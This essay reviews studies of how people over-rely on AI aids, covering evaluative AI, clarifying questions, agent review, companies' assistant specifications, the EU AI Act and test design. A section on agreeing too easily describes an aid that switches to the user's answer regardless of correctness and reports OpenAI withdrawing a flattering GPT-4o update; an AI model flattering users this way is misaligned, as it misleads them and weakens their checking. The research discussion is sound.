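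The AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions pointed people in a useful direction, but a misleading question can do harm. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes a designer using software to work out the shape of a bracket. An early question helped the designer correct a mistake in the forces on the bracket. A later one asked what would happen if the forces were set up incorrectly, and the designer changed a correct setting to a wrong one. Another designer answered a question by explaining a mistaken assumption, and became more committed to it.

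Danry's participants also judged single statements, which is much simpler than revising an essay. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for student writers, says the role of such questions in longer writing needs further study.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the machine gives evidence for and against each option, often without recommending any of them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for influenza. The doctor decides which possibilities to explore and when.

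In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence was calculated using the weight of evidence, which compares how common a feature is under one option with how common it is under the others. If 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses, then learning that a house is very well built triples the odds that it is expensive. The weight is the logarithm of that multiplier, so weights from different features can be added.

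One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported, and the last group saw the evidence for all three prices. The AI was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, price not named | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
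| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every possible price, instead of recommending one, reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points but increased disagreement with its right answers by 6.6 points. People took about as long to decide, and their stated probabilities were slightly more accurate. But the AI was often wrong, which favoured any design that reduced agreement with it. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, evaluative AI would lead to more right answers than recommendations only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer found the right one.

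Evidence can also be wrong, however it is presented. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and everyone followed it, but the right answer was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. He scored the estimates by their squared distance from the truth, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People with evaluative AI, who could click to see evidence for and against, scored 0.230 on average, compared with 0.200 for those working alone and 0.173 for those given only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. But people with evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per estimate,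 compared with about 41 in the other two groups.

Only 63% of the people who had to click to see the evidence looked at it in every round. Those who did usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, so they probably weren't using it to test an idea of their own, as Miller had intended. Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases he drew from (75%), which is close to the accuracy at which Le's figures suggest the advantage would disappear. This is only a possible explanation, because the tasks were so different.

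Neither experiment tested the idea on the experts Miller designed it for. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that gives evidence for different diagnoses of skin cancer, but Kornowicz reported later that year that nobody had tested it. For now, the case for evaluative AI is strongest where the AI is often wrong and the user knows enough to weigh the evidence.

### Questions that make people feel understood

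Assistants also increasingly ask questions to find out what the user wants. This should make their answers more useful, but it may also lead people to check them less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging a dinner.

Each task listed three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's reply followed those preferences. Two of the three replies each participant saw broke one of the requirements. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements on the same screen.

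| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reading the reply | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant. Asking only about trust would therefore not have revealed the change in how they used it.

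Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, which gave people more reason to ask for changes unrelated to the fault. The difference in how many people described the fault could also be due to chance. Comparing faults within the group that answered questions gives better evidence. They described only 23% of the faults in parts of the reply that the questions had covered, compared with 37% of the faults elsewhere in the reply. A person who has just told the assistant that they want to install the lock themselves, and sees that the reply reflects this, may take it as a sign that the rest of the paragraph is right too.

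### Answer, flag doubt or ask first

It makes more sense for an assistant to make people stop and think only where an error is likely and harmful, and where they can do something about it. The results on cognitive forcing suggest that doing this before every answer wastes time on answers that are already right and can lead people to reject good advice.

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a tax form is due. Self-employed people have a different deadline, and the user hasn't said whether they are self-employed. The assistant's best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a missed deadline will take five hours to sort out. If the assistant just answers and the user doesn't check, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 minutes = 60 minutes.

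The assistant could flag its doubt and link to the official page. Checking the page takes five minutes and catches nine errors in ten. Users who check lose an average of 11 minutes, including time lost to errors they miss, and the others lose an average of 60. If only half of users check, the overall average is 35.5 minutes. Alternatively, the assistant could ask whether the user is self-employed. This takes a minute and cuts the chance of an error to 4%, for an average loss of 13 minutes.

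Asking about the user's job helps when the assistant is unsure about the user's situation, but not when it is unsure because it doesn't know the tax rules well.

| What the assistant does | Unsure about the user's situation | Unsure about the tax rules |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 60 | 60 |
| Flags doubt and links to the page | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Asks, then answers | 13 | 61 |
| Asks, then flags doubt and links to the page | 10.1 | 36.5 |

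(Average minutes lost.)

The last figure assumes that the question doesn't affect checking. If it makes users feel so well understood that only a quarter of them check the page instead of half, the average loss rises from 36.5 to about 49 minutes. An irrelevant question can therefore be worse than no question, even if it takes only a minute to answer.

When the stakes are lower, the assistant should usually answer without asking first. If a wrong answer wastes only three minutes, answering at once loses 0.6 minutes on average, while asking first loses about 1.1. If the stakes are high and the user can't check the answer, they can't act on a warning, so the assistant should say it doesn't know or direct them to somebody who does.

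A flag also needs to point to the specific thing people should check. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who said afterwards that they had noticed the specific fault left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected something was wrong left it unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. A general note that the assistant can make mistakes may create the same vague suspicion and have little effect on what people do.

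A link to a source lets people check an answer they doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance. But people have to open the sources. In a pilot, Zheng's team planted factual errors that participants could find only by comparing the reply with its sources. One of 21 people found the factual error, while six noticed that the reply broke a requirement.

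### Work that takes hours to review

AI agents can now work for hours and return a finished program or report, which may contain hundreds of decisions. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the finished work has a 67% chance of containing no errors. With 50 steps, the chance is 36%. As the agent produces more work, a reviewer also has less time to check each decision.

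In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

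Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests, and AI had made them larger. Unless reviewers spent more time reviewing, each change got about half as much attention as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

This looks like complacency, but the proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Perhaps the human reviewers were sensibly spending less time on code that was good enough, or the automated reviewers were catching the errors. Even so, twice as many changes at the same rate means twice as many to undo. The rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, and some take a long time to appear. Code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and the rate would not reveal a loss of that knowledge.

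An agent can instead ask for approval as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

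This could be an improvement, because someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions will probably stop reading them. But it also gives people the job that Bainbridge thought they did badly, monitoring a system that nearly always works. We can't tell from the number of interruptions whether this is an improvement, because that number doesn't show how many errors people missed. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Such questions can prevent errors, but if people react as Zheng's participants did, they may also check the finished work less closely.

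Agents should ask for approval mainly before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending a message, and at points where a mistake would spoil the later work. If an agent misunderstands the goal at step 5 of 20, a review at that point saves redoing the next 15 steps. The reviewer also needs something quick to check, such as a test that fails if the program is wrong.

Reviewing the agent's plan in advance is one way to catch such a misunderstanding, but in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about the plan did no better than a "Proceed" button. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. A model that overlooks a step in a plan may overlook it again when writing the questions, so it would be better to draw some questions from the original request or from someone who knows the job.

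### What the companies ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that people will rely on the assistant and asks whether, on reflection, they would endorse that reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said that they want to improve their own skills, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic also says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it.

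The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats dependence mainly as an emotional issue. The assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. On practical decisions, the assistant may point out a problem with a user's plan but should generally leave the choice to them. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and goes further by asking it to encourage independent thinking.

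Both companies want the assistant to express uncertainty accurately. OpenAI is more specific, saying that the assistant should usually mention its doubt when this would affect what the user does, especially when an error could do serious harm. This advice fits the tax example, where a flag was useful only because some people acted on it. OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

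Anthropic's test of what people would endorse is good in principle, but an assistant can rarely apply it from a single request. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment later regretted how they had used AI, but at the time their requests would have looked like those of people who just wanted working code. Both documents also describe how the companies intend their assistants to behave, and only testing can show how closely the assistants match that intention.

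Assistants can let users say in advance that they want to learn. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude. These modes use questions, hints and short explanations to lead students towards an answer. Students can turn off OpenAI's mode at any time, which respects their choice but also lets them switch to getting plain answers when the work gets difficult.

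In the school experiment in Turkey, the tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did. But this result may not carry over to the companies' general study modes. The students could not switch to the plain chatbot, and the researchers had given the tutor the solutions to the exercises and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which a general study mode doesn't have.

Teachers can also prevent students from handing a decision over to an assistant. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a classroom assistant for a unit on climate change that asked for evidence and raised counter-arguments but would not make the decision. Students used it only in supervised sessions, after learning how to check its claims against sources, and the researchers recorded how often each student did so. This setting is much more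 controlled than one in which a student uses a chatbot alone, close to a deadline.

### When the assistant agrees too easily

Disagreement gives people a reason to re-examine their judgements. An assistant that flatters its users removes some of that disagreement, and it can do so while saying only things it would also say to other people.

Suppose that in the hundred invented cases, the aid is shown the person's answer first and switches to it in half of the 30 disagreements, regardless of who is right. That leaves 10 good corrections and 5 bad ones. If the person accepts the same proportions as before, they take 8 of the good ones and 3.5 of the bad ones, and their score falls from 79 to 74.5.

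The aid's agreement also becomes less informative. Before, the person and the aid were right in 86% of the cases where they agreed. Now they agree in 85 cases and are right in 65 of them, or 76%. This is only slightly better than the 70% the person gets right alone, but the person cannot tell that agreement has become less reliable, and the aid now agrees more often. If the aid gave in every time, its agreement would carry no information.

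A measure of over-reliance could miss this entirely. The person accepts fewer bad corrections than before (3.5 instead of 7) because the aid offers fewer. The extra errors are ones the person made and the aid confirmed as correct.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. People may well approve of answers that agree with them, so training an assistant on their approval can teach it to agree.

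### What the law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system.

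These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias has limited effect by itself. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the bias, but missed just as many problems that the aid failed to report. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law puts too much responsibility on the companies that build these systems. Bias also depends on how an employer uses the system, including how many cases it expects each person to review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how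 people work with AI, and that both builders and employers should be responsible for the result.

Article 14 also requires that when a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, two competent people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt police and border authorities. This might have helped the man arrested in Reno, if the second person had looked at his licence without first hearing the officer's theory. It would help less if the second person saw only the system's match and a colleague's approval. Skitka found that students who monitored with a partner did no better than those who worked alone, but her pairs worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

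### Who should decide how much friction there is

Many people will find it patronising if an assistant makes them think before it answers. An adult who asks for a recipe or a line of code has usually decided that the answer is worth more than the practice, and a company has no obvious right to overrule them. The person also knows things the designer doesn't, such as how much the result matters and how tired they are.

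This objection is strong when nobody asked for the friction and it protects only the user, but much weaker when somebody else bears the loss. The client who lost the New York trademark case had not agreed to let his lawyer skip the checks, and a patient has not agreed to let a radiologist skip them. A hospital that makes its doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's protects patients, just as it does by requiring doctors to wash their hands.

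When only the user is affected, designers can let people choose their level of friction in advance, as study modes do. People often want to learn something in the morning but give up on it by the afternoon. An assistant that held them to their earlier choice for an hour, unless they took some trouble to cancel it, would be enforcing their own decision. A link to a source is even less intrusive because users can ignore it.

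Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid friction. Xu and colleagues argue that a belief in "zero-friction" design leads companies to exploit people's reluctance to think. As evidence, they used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI, and report that 67.3% of the 2026 papers favoured ease of use. This shows what researchers write about, but it doesn't show what companies sell or how their products affect people. A tool can also be easy to use without making its answers hard to check.

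The experiment on clarifying questions is better evidence that satisfying users can conflict with getting them to check answers. The assistant that asked questions got higher satisfaction ratings, but people spent less time reading its replies and accepted more of the faulty ones. A company that chose between the two versions by customer ratings would have picked the one that people checked less. Buçinca's participants likewise gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Employers who buy these tools for their staff may have more reason than individual users to pay for checking, because they bear the cost of the errors.

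### How to test a design

To find out whether a design supports judgement, researchers need to know which of the AI's answers are wrong. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 100 people who each see 20 answers will see only about 40 errors in total, so most researchers plant errors instead of waiting for the AI to make them. If they plant too many, participants become suspicious, or a design that makes people reject everything looks better than it is.

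One solution is to plant only a few, measure how people treat right and wrong answers separately, and then calculate the effect at a realistic error rate. Suppose the AI is right a proportion a of the time, and accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A design that makes people accept more of both does more good than harm when

a × (rise in right answers accepted) > k × (1 − a) × (rise in wrong answers accepted).

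With clarifying questions, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones. If rejecting a correct reply is as harmful as accepting a faulty one, the questions do more good than harm as long as the assistant is right more than 46% of the time. If accepting a faulty reply is ten times as harmful, that threshold rises to about 90%. These thresholds are only illustrative, since some people rejected correct replies for good reasons of their own, but they do mean that the same design could suit an assistant that recommends restaurants and be a bad choice for one that checks medicines.

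The planted errors should also vary in how much effort they take to check. A design may help people catch a broken requirement on the same screen but not a false claim that takes two clicks to check, or the reverse. Researchers should compare the results with those of the person alone and the AI alone, and count all the time the design takes. The questions in Zheng's experiment saved people about 46 seconds of reading and evaluating each reply, but that figure excludes the time they spent answering the questions.

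Testing an assistant in a single session can't show how it affects people's own abilities. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measured performance with AI separately from the skill people kept, and found that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not leave them better at recognising it. Tests given only during the conversations would have wrongly suggested that people were learning.

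In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose a main index that compares the performance of the person and AI together with that of the better of the two alone. In the hundred cases, that gives (79 − 80) / 80, a loss of just over 1%. They also propose regular tests without AI to measure how fast the person's unaided performance changes. If the unaided score fell from 70 to 64 over six months, the rate would be −1 point per month. They count a system as supporting people's thinking only if the index is positive and unaided performance is not falling. So far they have tried these measures only in a computer simulation, where the person and AI could do better together only after they added a term for useful interaction between the two.

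Measuring the rate of change requires a comparison group, because people still learning a job would have improved anyway. A trainee whose unaided score stays at 70 for six months may look unharmed, even though colleagues without the AI have reached 80. The later test should also include some AI answers with new planted errors. An employer may not mind if staff get slower at writing reports by themselves, but needs to know whether they can still tell when the AI's report is wrong.
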